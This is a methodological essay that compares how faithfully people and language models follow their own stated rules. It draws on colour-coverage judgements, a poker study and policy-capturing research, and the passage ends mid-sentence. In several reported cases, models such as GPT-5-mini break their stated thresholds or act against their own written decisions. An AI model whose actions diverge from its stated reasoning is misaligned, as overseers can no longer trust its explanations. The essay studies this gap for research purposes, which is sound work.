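Another option is to estimate everyone's thresholds together. In the main task that Courtin and colleagues analysed, people heard a series of tones and judged whether it was faster or slower than their own heartbeat. Many researchers estimate a threshold for each person and then treat it as an exact measurement. Courtin and colleagues instead fit one hierarchical model to all the individual answers. It estimates each person's curve, the group average and the spread around that average at the same time. People with few or noisy answers end up closer to the average. As an approximation, the weight on a person's own data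 is

*w* = σ² / (σ² + *s*²)

where σ is the spread of thresholds between people and *s* is the standard error of this person's estimate. Suppose the group average is 30%, the spread is 15 points, and one person's answers point to 50%. With a standard error of 4 points, *w* is 0.93 and the estimate becomes 49%. With a standard error of 10 points, *w* is 0.69 and the estimate becomes 44%.

People and models need separate group averages in such a model. A shared average would pull the two groups' estimates towards each other and understate the difference between them. Fitting can also fail. When Courtin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data from 50 people with 80 trials each, they had to discard 8% to 19% of the fits, mostly because of technical problems such as the program not settling on an answer. An experimenter planning 39 trials per person should run the same kind of simulation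 before collecting data.

### One curve for everyone

It is tempting to avoid these difficulties by averaging everyone's answers and fitting a single curve. This can give a badly wrong picture of the individuals. Imagine four people with perfectly sharp thresholds of 15%, 25%, 35% and 65%:

| Threshold | 0–10% | 20% | 30% | 40–60% | 70–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | white | red | red | red | red |
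| 25% | white | white | red | red | red |
| 35% | white | white | white | red | red |
| 65% | white | white | white | white | red |
| Share answering "red" | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

A curve fitted to the bottom row has a midpoint of about 36% and rises from 10% to 90% over a span of 47 points. It looks like the curve of one person who is unsure about any apple between a tenth and three fifths red, even though none of the four is unsure about any apple.

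Scoring everyone against the mean threshold also produces false violations. The mean of the four thresholds is 35%, so the first person appears to break the rule at 20% and 30%, the second at 30%, and the fourth at 40%, 50%, 55% and 60%. That makes seven apparent violations in 52 decisions, or 13%, even though each person follows their own threshold exactly.

Real people differ at least as much in the thresholds they state. If the stated thresholds in the colour study's rule-first group were roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation of almost 23 points means that only about a third of these people were within ten points of the average. The near-zero agreement coefficient among people who saw the same drawings shows that sharing a set of drawings did not make their thresholds more alike. It is weaker evidence of this spread than it seems, because it would also be near zero if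 everyone had answered 59%, 60% or 61%, a possibility that the standard deviation rules out.

It therefore matters whether Nemitz and colleagues scored each person against that person's own stated threshold. They define human faithfulness as the percentage of cases in which participants "adhered to their stated threshold", which implies that they did. The results fit this reading. If everyone had been scored against a shared threshold of 60.05%, the faithful answer for a 60% red apple would have been "white". Almost nobody answers "white" at that level, so faithfulness would have been close to zero there. In fact, faithfulness was lowest at 50% coverage, at about 30%. Individual scoring would produce roughly that figure, because about two thirds of the rule-first group would have stated a threshold above 50%, and if nearly all of them called a half-red apple "red", only the remaining third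 would be faithful.

Nemitz and colleagues don't explain how they estimated the observed thresholds, which averaged 33% for people who stated their rule first and 26% for those who stated it last. They report that faithfulness stays above 80% when they score people against observed thresholds. If the whole rule-last group had a single threshold of 26%, "white" would be the faithful answer at 20% coverage. But only about 70% of all human answers for familiar objects were "white" at that level, and the share was lower in the rule-last group, so that group's faithfulness there would be below 80%. Either each person had their own observed threshold, or the 80% is an average over coverage levels. Anyone who reuses the data should check the released code to find out which.

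Averages can also create a relationship that no individual shows. People's stated thresholds are, on average, about twice their observed ones. Imagine one person who states 40% and switches at 40%, and another who states 80% and switches at 20%. Their averages are 60% and 30%, a ratio of two to one, even though the first person follows their stated rule and the second switches at a quarter of the coverage they state. A researcher has to plot each person's observed threshold against their stated one before claiming that people in general switch at half the coverage they state.

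Pooling is just as risky for models, even though each model is a single respondent. A model may switch at 10% for an apple and at 40% for a forklift. The average over objects would then rise gradually, even though the model switches abruptly for each one. Fitting a separate curve to each drawing avoids this problem. The images that both groups saw include each expected-colour drawing at only about six of the thirteen levels, on average, but the models can easily be run on all thirteen.

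Researchers sometimes create simulated participants instead. In *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) showed people and image classifiers a series of pictures that gradually change from a duck into a rabbit. For each picture, they used the classifier's probability for each label to draw one random "duck" or "rabbit" answer. They treated each set of answers as one simulated participant, made as many of these as there were people, and fitted the same curve to both groups. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did and had sharper curves.

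This puts both groups' answers in the same format. However, the simulated participants are copies of one classifier that differ only by chance, whereas people have different thresholds. The spread among the copies measures sampling noise, so an experimenter shouldn't compare it with the spread among people.

### Counting violations

Suppose a person states a threshold of 60% but starts naming the colour at 33%, which are the averages for people who gave their rule first. A model states 50% but names the colour from 20% upwards. The person breaks their rule at 40%, 50% and 55%, and the model breaks its rule at 20%, 30% and 40%. Both follow their stated rules at ten of the thirteen levels, or 77%.

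Calling the person faithful and the model unfaithful would require evidence beyond these decisions. Nemitz and colleagues offer such evidence when they argue that people misjudge how much colour they see. But their argument is an explanation of the violations and should not change the score.

The tie depends partly on the choice of levels. With a drawing at every whole percentage from 0 to 100, the person would be faithful on 73% of the drawings and the model on 70%. With only the five levels from 20% to 55%, both rates would be 40%. A faithfulness rate therefore means little unless the experimenter also says which levels it covers.

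The published scores are easier to compare when people and models appear in the same table. These are the lowest points that Nemitz and colleagues report, where "lowest" refers to the worst levels of coverage:

| Respondents | Against stated thresholds | Against observed thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 30% | Above 80% |
| GPT-5-mini | About 40% | No figure |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 40% | No figure |
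| Qwen3.5-9B, expected colours | Almost 20% | No figure |

Judged against their stated thresholds, people at their worst coverage levels do somewhat worse than GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the more faithful models. The comparison is rough because the model scores are averages over four prompts, and because people do worst at 40% and 50% coverage while models do badly from 20% upwards. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that people keep to their stated thresholds and models don't. People look much better only in the second column, which has no model scores for comparison.

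### Scoring against the observed threshold

A high score against the observed threshold also shows only that someone's decisions are consistent with each other, not that they follow the stated rule, which the score doesn't use. Someone who states a threshold of 10% but switches at 90% scores 100%, because their decisions fit a threshold of 90% perfectly. So does anyone else with a sharp threshold, whatever rule they state.

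It is also too high because the experimenter chooses the threshold that best fits the same decisions being scored. Suppose a respondent flips a coin for each drawing. The best-fitting threshold will match 69% of the answers on average with one drawing at each of thirteen levels, and 61% with three drawings per level. On new drawings, any threshold would match only half on average.

Scoring on separate trials removes this advantage:

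1. Split each respondent's decisions in two, so that both halves cover all the levels.
2. Estimate the threshold from the first half and score the second half against it.
3. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two scores.

The coin-flipper now scores about 50%. Courtin and colleagues use a finer version of the same idea, leave-one-out cross-validation, to decide which type of curve fits best. This method measures how well a model fitted to all the other answers predicts each answer. Their software approximates this without refitting the model for every answer.

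A stated threshold needs no such correction if the respondent gave it before seeing the drawings. People who state a threshold afterwards may adjust it to fit what they remember doing, so scores for the rule-first and rule-last groups should be kept separate.

The score on held-out trials estimates how well any fixed threshold could predict a respondent's decisions, so it is most useful alongside the score against the stated threshold. If a respondent scores 77% against the stated threshold and 98% against the observed one, the decisions closely follow a fixed threshold, but the stated number is wrong. If the scores are 77% and 79%, no other number would have done much better, and the respondent has no stable threshold for these drawings. Computing both scores for people and models would show whether the models' violations come from misstating a stable threshold or from not having one.

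### Distance from the threshold

A simple count treats all violations alike. Someone with a stated threshold of 60% who calls a 55% red apple "red" has made a small error, while calling a 5% red apple "red" is a large one. To distinguish between them, the experimenter can calculate how far each drawing is from the stated threshold:

*m* = *c* − *T*

This is the decision margin, which is negative when the drawing has too little colour for the rule and positive when it has more than enough. In the earlier example, the person's three violations have margins of −20, −10 and −5 points, and the model's have margins of −30, −20 and −10. The average distance is 12 points for the person and 20 for the model, so the measure distinguishes two respondents with the same faithfulness rate.

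Nemitz and colleagues grouped the models' decisions by margin, from −60 to +60, and plotted how often each model named the colour. A perfectly faithful respondent would produce a step, from 0% below the threshold to 100% above it. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. It almost never named the colour at negative margins, and its curve rose steeply near zero. The other four models' curves rose gradually, and these models often named the colour far below their thresholds. Part of this gradual rise may come from pooling objects and prompts with different thresholds.

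Each curve's calibration error is its average distance from the ideal step over all levels of coverage:

| Model | Expected colours | Unexpected colours | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.8 | 21.7 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.2 | 31.1 | 23.4 |

Below the threshold, the gap is the share of answers that wrongly name the colour, and above it, the share that are wrongly "white". Averaging the gaps gives the average rate of violations, with every level counting equally, so despite its name, this figure doesn't give more weight to larger errors. The table has no human row, but the same arithmetic works for people. Someone who states a threshold of 60% but switches at 33% violates their rule at three of thirteen levels, an error of 23. That is slightly better than GPT-5-mini's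 error with expected colours and worse than its error with shapes. A proper human figure would average all the individuals' errors.

The table also helps explain the study's best-known number, GPT-5-mini's violation rate of nearly 60% on objects strongly associated with one colour. The model's average error on those objects is only 25, but the two figures can both be right if they cover different coverage levels. The violation rate matches the model's lowest faithfulness, about 40%, which occurs somewhere between 20% and 50% coverage. The average error covers all thirteen levels, including the five from 60% upwards, where the model nearly always names the colour and is usually right to do so.

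For example, a violation rate of 60% at four levels, 25% at three levels and zero at the other six would average 24%. The 60% is therefore best read as GPT-5-mini's rate at its worst levels. Quoting it as an overall rate makes the model look more than twice as unfaithful as it was. People's violation rate at their worst level is about 70%.

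## Telling a misjudged quantity from a broken rule

In the colour task, a decision has three parts:

1. The rule is a threshold *T*, such as 60%.
2. The estimate *e* is how much of the drawing the respondent thinks is coloured.
3. The application is the comparison of *e* with *T*. The rule requires "red" if *e* is at least *T*.

The faithfulness rate compares the answer with the true coverage *c* and doesn't account for the estimated coverage. Suppose Ines has a threshold of 60% and sees an apple that is 45% red but looks about 65% red to her. She answers "red", as her rule requires, but the experimenter records a violation. The experimenter would record the same violation if she had judged the coverage correctly and called the apple red anyway.

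Anyone predicting Ines's answers from her rule will be wrong whether she misjudges a quantity or breaks the rule, but the remedies differ. Better figures would help a loan officer who misreads incomes, but not one who reads them correctly and then ignores the lending policy.

### The case that people misjudge coverage

Nemitz and colleagues give three reasons for attributing people's violations to overestimated coverage.

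Stated and observed thresholds were both higher when people gave their rule first. People who gave their rule before the drawings stated 60% on average and switched at 33%, while those who gave it afterwards stated 52% and switched at 26%. The researchers infer that stating a rule influences later decisions. Both groups saw the same 37 sets of drawings, so the drawings can't explain the difference. If people were randomly assigned to an order, asking for the rule first raised the observed threshold by about 7 points.

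It doesn't show that people were following the number they gave. The question may have made everyone more cautious. The rule-last group also made all its decisions before anyone asked for a number, so its parallel gap can't come from trying to follow an already stated rule.

A better test is to compare each person's stated and observed thresholds in the rule-first group. If people follow their own numbers, someone who states 80% should switch later than someone who states 40%. If everyone also overestimates coverage by a factor of about 1.8 (60/33), observed thresholds should have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 23 for stated thresholds. A correlation near zero between the two would be strong evidence against misjudged coverage as the explanation.

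The second reason is that people were least confident between 20% and 55% coverage, where they also broke their rules most often. This fits a misjudged quantity, but it also fits most other explanations, because people tend to be unsure near the point where their answers change, whatever the cause of the change.

The third reason is that earlier research found that people overestimate coverage. The size of that error decides whether it can explain the gap.

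### How much overestimation the gap needs

Someone who applies a 60% rule correctly but switches at 33% must see a drawing that is 33% coloured as 60% coloured. That is an overestimate of 27 points, or 82% of the true value. The rule-last group would have to overestimate by 26 points, or about 100% of the true value.

Nemitz and colleagues cite an overestimate of "10%–20%" from Chan and Wang's *Human factors in color-based image retrieval* (2004). That experiment concerned image search, where a user may ask for pictures that are half green and half white. Venters's *Query by Colour* (2011) reports that the experiment's average estimates of the size of colour blocks were too high, and that estimates of mid-size blocks varied most. Venters gives no figure for the error, and Nemitz and colleagues don't say whether "10%–20%" means percentage points or a proportion of the true value. The table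 shows both readings for a person with a 60% rule.

| Meaning of "10%–20%" | A 33% drawing looks | The person should switch at | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 43–53% coloured | 40–50% | 7–17 points |
| Proportion of the true value | 36–40% coloured | 50–55% | 20–24 points |

Even on the more generous reading, overestimation explains only 10 to 20 of the 27 points. Solid blocks may be easier to judge than patches scattered over an apple, so the error could be larger in the colour study, though it could also be smaller.

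Nemitz and colleagues also cite *Overestimation of variability in ensembles of color value and size* (Warden, Witt and colleagues, 2025), which did not measure coverage. In its first experiment, people saw nine circles one after another, all in shades of one colour, and judged how much the shades varied. They overestimated the variation by 9% of its true value for blue, 15% for red and 47% for green.

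The work suggests why a single percentage may not describe the error. When people adjusted a row of green circles to match the variation they had seen, they overestimated the smallest variation by 160% and underestimated the largest by 4%. Warden and colleagues find some evidence that people's estimates drift towards the average of everything they have seen. The colour study's thirteen levels average 47%, so such drift could make a 33% drawing look at most 47% coloured, and it can't account for the gap either.

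The error in coverage can't be constant in any case. Adding 27 points would make a blank apple look more than a quarter red, and multiplying by 1.8 would make a 60% apple look 108% red. A curve that runs from 0 to 100 avoids both problems:

*e* = 100 × (*c* / 100)<sup>0.46</sup>

This curve turns 33% into 60% and 26% into 54%, so it roughly fits the averages of both groups. It also implies that a drawing with 10% coverage looks 35% coloured and one with 50% coverage looks 73% coloured. An experimenter could check these predictions by asking a few dozen people to estimate how much of some drawings is coloured.

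The spread of stated thresholds allows another test. Suppose the thresholds are roughly normally distributed and everyone overestimates coverage by 20 percentage points, so that a half-coloured drawing looks 70% coloured. People who stated 50% or less will name the colour, as their rule requires at the true coverage. People who stated more than 70% will answer "white", which also follows their rule. Together they make up about two thirds of either group, so faithfulness at 50% coverage should be about 66%. With the steeper curve above, it should still be a little over 60%.

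The reported figure is about 30%, so many people who stated thresholds of 75% or more must have called half-coloured drawings coloured. Misjudgement could explain this only if the people with the highest thresholds also overestimated the most. The same 20-point error fits better at 20% coverage, where it predicts colour answers in about 24% of cases, compared with an actual figure of about 30% for familiar objects. Overestimation may therefore explain many of the early colour answers, but it leaves most of the violations in the middle of the range unexplained.

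### Only the models estimated coverage

The colour study asked the models "What percent of pixels in the [OBJECT] are [COLOR]?" but never asked people how much of a drawing was coloured. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini gave estimates close to the true values, while GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B tended to overestimate.

Misjudging the amount of colour could therefore explain some of the apparent rule-breaking by three of the five models, as it could for people. If GPT-5 states a threshold of 50% and estimates that a 35% red apple is 52% red, it follows its rule by answering "red". Model size doesn't predict accuracy here, since GPT-5 overestimated the colour and the smaller GPT-5-mini did not. This conflicts with the statement by Nemitz and colleagues that the larger models know how much colour is present.

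GPT-5-mini provides the best evidence of rule-breaking because its estimates were close but it still broke its rule in most cases at its worst levels. In one reply it set a threshold of 50%, described an apple as "predominantly white" and still answered "red".

Claude Opus 4.6 also broke its rules, though less often and less clearly, because its estimates depended on the prompt. For the apple that was 10% red, its estimates ranged from 10–15%, when it had named the colour first, to 30–40% under the text-only prompt. Accurate answers to a separate question therefore don't guarantee an accurate estimate during the decision. Suppose it overshoots by 25 points again on an apple that is 45% red. It would estimate 70%, which is above its 65% threshold, and correctly apply its rule by answering "red", but the experimenter would count a violation. Under the image-first prompt, however, it answered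 "red" although its own estimate was below its threshold, so it misapplied the rule.

Nemitz and colleagues' other reason for treating models differently is that models were least faithful at coverage well below their stated thresholds, which they take as a sign that the models were not just misjudging cases near the boundary. But people's average switch point was also 26 or 27 points below their average stated threshold. If that distance is evidence against misjudgement in models, it should be evidence against it in people too.

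Even for the three models that overestimate coverage, overestimation can't easily explain the colours they named for blank objects. It also can't explain why models were less faithful with apples than with circles, unless they overestimate coverage more on apples. That is easy to check. The researchers asked the models to estimate the coverage in each image, so anyone with those replies can rescore the models' existing decisions against them. People's decisions can't be rescored without new data.

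### Other explanations for the human gap

People may have seen the white areas as blank paper. Someone who thinks of a line drawing as unfinished colouring may call it red once a fair amount of it is red, because red is the only colour added. The same person could sincerely state a 60% rule while imagining a real apple that is part red and part white. To test this, the experimenter can fill the rest of the drawing with a second colour, so that a 40% red apple is also 60% blue. If people then wait until red covers 60% before answering "red", the white areas caused the gap between their stated rule and their earlier answers.

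The slider may also have distorted the rule itself. If it started at 50, people without a clear rule may have left it near the middle. The rule-last average of 52% isn't statistically different from 50%, because with about 74 people in the group its standard error is roughly 2.4 points. The rule-first average of 60% is clearly higher, so the starting point can't explain the whole gap.

A third possibility is that people judge how widely the colour is spread, not how much area it covers. The program scattered its patches at random, so an apple with 35% coverage has red in nearly every part. Pappas and other researchers have studied a related question by creating textures with the same percentages of each colour in different patterns and asking people which contained more of a target colour. In the colour task, the experimenter could compare scattered patches with a single solid block at the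 same coverage. If people name the colour earlier for the scattered patches, the arrangement matters as well as the amount.

To help choose between these explanations, the experimenter can add a condition with the true figure printed under each drawing ("40% of the area inside the lines is red"), so that no one has to estimate it. If misjudgement caused the violations, people with a 60% rule should now switch at 60%. If they still switch near 33%, they are applying some other rule, or none. Models can receive the same sentence in the prompt.

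### A poker experiment that records each step

In the colour study, researchers have to infer what happened between the rule and the answer. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, instead had models write down those steps while they played Texas Hold'em poker. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner, none of which is a current leading model.

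At each turn a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it. A player who faces no bet can also check, which means staying in without paying. Two numbers matter for the choice. Equity is the player's chance of winning, and pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10 / 60, or 0.167. Wang's rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. For each decision, a program calculated the true equity from 500 random simulations and applied the same kind of rule to find a reference action.

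In the main diagnostic test, the model had to write four labelled lines before acting: its estimate of equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. Wang could then see where a wrong action came from. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42, gave the pot odds as 0.167 and copied the rule correctly. The rule required a raise, but the model chose to call because of the hand's "marginal strength".

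#### From decision to action

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) described a "knowing–doing" gap, in which models' actions diverge from their reasoning. Wang later asked whether the gap arises before or after the model states its decision.

Almost none of the mismatch between a model's stated rule and its action arises after the model has decided what to do. When the model marked its decision with an explicit label, its action contradicted that label in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead guessed the decision from phrases in the free text, the apparent mismatch was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Gemini. The program took the last phrase that looked like a decision, and models often mention actions they then reject.

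In the colour task, asking for a labelled answer at the end of each open reply would avoid the same mistake.

#### From estimate to decision

Claude Haiku 4.5 completed all four lines in 1,928 of 2,032 decisions. It chose the reference action 62.1% of the time. Wang sorted the errors with readable lines into three kinds, and did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner:

| Source of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
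|---|---|---|
| Estimate of equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Reasonable estimate, rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In the revised paper, no single cause dominates Haiku's errors, and the mix of causes varies by model. A faithfulness score alone would not have distinguished a bad estimate from a misapplied rule.

The true rate of misapplication could be higher than the table suggests, because Wang counted misapplications only among decisions that differed from the reference action. If a model overestimates its equity and then ignores its rule, the two mistakes can cancel out, and neither is counted. If they don't cancel out, the decision is counted under bad estimates. The 0.15 tolerance is also three times as wide as the 0.05 margin between calling and raising, so an estimate that passes as reasonable can still change the correct action.

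Wang also writes of the model's own restated rule, but the model copied that rule from the prompt and may not have agreed with it. It had good reason to disagree, because when a player can check for free, the pot odds are zero and the rule requires a raise with any equity above 0.05. Few poker players would do that. Breaking such a rule is still a failure to follow instructions, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model can accurately describe how it makes decisions.

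Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were more cautious than the rule. Wang concludes that the model let doubts about its hand override the numbers, since arithmetic errors would go both ways. But when the rule requires a raise, every possible violation is more cautious than the rule, so the figure would be more informative alongside the number of times the rule required each action. The size of the errors supports Wang's reading better, because stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, which is too much for a slip near the threshold.

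Wang then told the model to apply the rule mechanically and not to comment on the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. The model was therefore capable of avoiding many of the misapplications. However, the instruction also said that the model "MUST raise" when the numbers required it, even with a weak-looking hand, which may have encouraged raising in general. A neutral instruction, such as "Apply your rule exactly", would separate better rule-following from a general increase in raising.

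#### Adding people

The poker study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people make the same mix of errors. An experimenter could add one by showing people saved situations from the models' games. Fifty people with 40 situations each would make 2,000 decisions, about as many as Haiku made. Saved situations are better than live play, where the people and the models would soon face different hands.

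The human participants should be regular poker players, since beginners' errors in guessing equity would mostly reflect inexperience. They would fill in the same four lines as the models. Both groups should first state their own rule for when to fold, call and raise and play a set of hands under it, then play a second set under Wang's rule. Comparing the two sets would show whether respondents follow their own rules better than one they are given. Some people and some models should play without the four lines, to check whether filling them in changes how they play.

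Wang's software already lets people play against models. Its training mode would be unsuitable because it shows the player's equity and a suggested action before each decision.

### Scoring decisions against the respondent's own estimate

The colour task can record the same three parts with one extra block of questions:

1. Each respondent states a threshold for the area inside the lines.
2. The respondent names the colour of each drawing, without giving any numbers.
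3. The drawings return in a new order, and the respondent types the percentage that is coloured. A few drawings appear twice, to show how much the estimates vary.
4. The experimenter scores every decision against the true coverage and again against the respondent's estimate.

At the colour study's average pace, a person would take about five and a half minutes to estimate the red area in 39 drawings, three at each level. Half the respondents should make their estimates after the decisions, because typing a number first could make people apply their rule more carefully than usual. The other half should make them first, because people might adjust later estimates to justify their decisions. Some respondents should estimate the white area instead. If people overestimate white as well as red, they are overestimating whichever colour the question mentions, and the error may not affect their decisions.

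Models answer the same questions. Claude Opus 4.6's estimates changed with the prompt, so the experimenter should ask for estimates both in a new chat and in the chat that contains the decision.

The two scores sort each decision into one of four groups:

| Matches the rule by true coverage? | Matches the rule by own estimate? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Followed the rule |
| No | Yes | Misjudged the coverage, followed the rule |
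| No | No | Misapplied the rule |
| Yes | No | Misjudged the coverage and misapplied the rule, and the errors cancelled out |

For example, Ines and a model both state a threshold of 60%, and both answer "red" from 40% coverage upwards. Their estimates differ:

| True coverage | Both answer | Ines's estimate | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | White | 42% | 31% |
| 40% | Red | 50% | 41% |
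| 50% | Red | 64% | 49% |
| 55% | Red | 70% | 56% |
| 60% | Red | 75% | 63% |

At the other eight levels, both Ines and the model follow their rule on either score. Against true coverage, both break it at 40%, 50% and 55%, so each is faithful on ten of thirteen drawings, or 77%. Against her own estimates, Ines breaks it only at 40%, so misjudgement explains two of her three violations and her score rises to 92%. The model's score stays at 77% against its own estimates, so misjudgement explains none of its violations.

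An estimate near the threshold may fall on the wrong side of it. If Ines's repeated estimates of the same drawing have a standard deviation of 8 points, her 64% is only half a standard deviation above her 60% threshold, and there is roughly a 30% chance that the apple looked less than 60% red when she named its colour. The experimenter can set aside decisions whose estimates are within one standard deviation of the threshold and report them separately. For Ines, this removes one drawing and leaves eleven matches out of twelve, which is still 92%.

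## Rules with several factors: reported weights against fitted weights

The colour of a drawing depends on one quantity, so a single threshold can serve as the rule, but many decisions depend on several quantities. For example, a landlord may accept a lower income from an applicant with excellent references, so no fixed income threshold describes her decisions. Her rule is a set of weights that specify how much each attribute counts.

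The comparison has the same form, with reported weights replacing the stated threshold and fitted weights replacing the observed threshold. Respondents give the reported weights when asked how much each attribute mattered, and a regression estimates the fitted weights from their choices. Psychologists call this kind of estimation policy capturing and have used it since the 1970s to study how well people know their own judgements.

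### A worked example with three attributes

Ines chooses between two homes, A and B, 100 times. Each home has a score from 0 to 1 for size, light and quiet. The usual analysis is a logistic regression:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>*d*<sub>3</sub>)))

Here *d*<sub>1</sub> is A's size minus B's, *d*<sub>2</sub> and *d*<sub>3</sub> are the corresponding differences in light and quiet, and the *b*s are the fitted weights. A program estimates the weights from her 100 choices, just as it estimates the curve for coverage.

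| Attribute | Reported weight | Fitted weight | Fitted weight, with the largest set to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 2.0 | 50 |
| Light | 60 | 4.0 | 100 |
| Quiet | 20 | 1.0 | 25 |

Ines believes size matters most to her, but light has twice as much effect on her choices. The correlation between her reported and fitted weights is 0.50.

In one pair, A is larger by 0.6, darker by 0.5 and quieter by 0.1. With her reported weights, A's advantage is 80 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 20, so her stated rule picks A. With her fitted weights, the sum is 2.0 × 0.6 − 4.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.1 = −0.7, which gives her a 33% chance of choosing A, so she will probably break her rule by choosing B.

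Such pairs are less common than a correlation of 0.50 suggests. If the three differences are independent and have the same normal distribution, the two sets of weights favour the same home in about 86% of pairs. Ines's real choices would match her stated rule somewhat less often, because they are partly random. The experimenter should report the share of matching choices as well as the correlation, because anyone who wants to predict her choices needs to know that share.

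The attributes have to vary independently. If the larger home is always the brighter one, no regression can separate the two weights. Pairs in which one home is better in every way are also nearly useless, because any sensible weights lead to the same choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, therefore kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute.

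A regression also covers only the attributes that the experimenter thought to measure. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI answers, such as factuality, mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey did not ask about, were at least as strongly related to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities. People who prioritised a quality favoured answers from models that other people considered strong on it, but they did not favour answers that scored higher on the text-based measure of it. Poor agreement between reported and fitted weights may therefore mean only that the experimenter measured something other than what the person had in mind.

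### Do people know what moves them?

In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements. When asked for a reason, people draw on a theory of what would plausibly influence a person. This gives the right answer only when the real influence happens to be an obvious one. On this view, Ines says "size" because everybody knows that people want bigger homes.

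Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that early tests of this idea assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes. Many people take shortcuts, and a person who described a shortcut correctly could still have seemed unaware of how they chose. The researchers allowed for three shortcuts:

- choosing by a single attribute and ignoring the rest
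- giving every attribute that counts the same weight
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

The shortcuts can change the choice. In the pair above, Ines picks B if she looks only at light, and A if she weighs all three attributes equally. The possible combinations of shortcuts, together with the full weighted sum, make six models of how a person chooses. The full weighted sum fitted only 40% of people.

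Each participant made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. The options were rental homes in two studies and real films in a third, where participants got to watch the trailer for one of their chosen films at the end. After choosing, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used each shortcut.

| Study | Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | The same, without people who used one attribute | Described all three shortcuts correctly |
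|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The middle column matters because about half of the people in the home studies relied on one attribute and could get a correlation of 1 just by naming it. Leaving them out lowers the averages only slightly. Guessing would describe the shortcuts correctly 17% of the time. Even perfect reports would not have scored 100%, because the fitting program misidentified the shortcuts of some simulated decision-makers.

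These correlations were higher than most decision scientists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 of them and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher. Individual participants in the studies ranged from perfect accuracy to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective they considered themselves did not predict who would do well.

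The results don't entirely refute Nisbett and Wilson. Participants saw all nine attributes in a labelled table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson most doubted that people could report influences they wouldn't think of, and the table contained no influences of that kind. People may be good at reporting how they weigh attributes in front of them but bad at noticing other influences on their choices. To test this, Morris and colleagues suggest adding a subtle visual cue that shifts people's choices and checking whether their reports change accordingly.

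### The observer control

Accurate reports don't prove that people can observe their own decision-making. Someone could remember repeatedly choosing the brighter home and infer how much weight they gave to light, as any onlooker could. General knowledge of what people want from a home would also help them estimate it.

Morris and colleagues tested how well an onlooker could infer another person's decision process from their choices. They paired each new participant, the observer, with someone from an earlier study, the decider. The observer saw all of the decider's choices, clicked the same options, and then answered the same questions about the decider. Observers earned a bonus for accuracy and deciders did not, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to explain poor accuracy among observers.

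| Choices | Deciders' average correlation | Observers' average correlation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 0.80 | About 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Films | 0.57 | About 0.32 | 0.25 |

An attentive stranger could thus achieve most of the accuracy for homes. The remaining 0.17 is the evidence for self-knowledge, but it may not all come from introspection. A decider may remember having always hated small flats, for example. Morris and colleagues don't claim to have ruled this out, but they consider it unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because deciders with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate, and neither were observers of a similar age and background to their decider.

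A similar control for models gave the opposite result. Blandfort and Pawar showed models examples of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict how they would act in other situations. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, compared with 0.28 for an outside analyst given the same examples. These correlations don't measure weights, so they can't be compared with the figures for homes and films, but they give no sign that the models had an advantage over an outsider.

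### Giving a model weights that nobody could guess

A model's ordinary preferences are hard to use in such a test, because they mostly follow common sense. A model that favours large, light homes can report this correctly just by describing what most people like. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided the problem by giving models random preferences:

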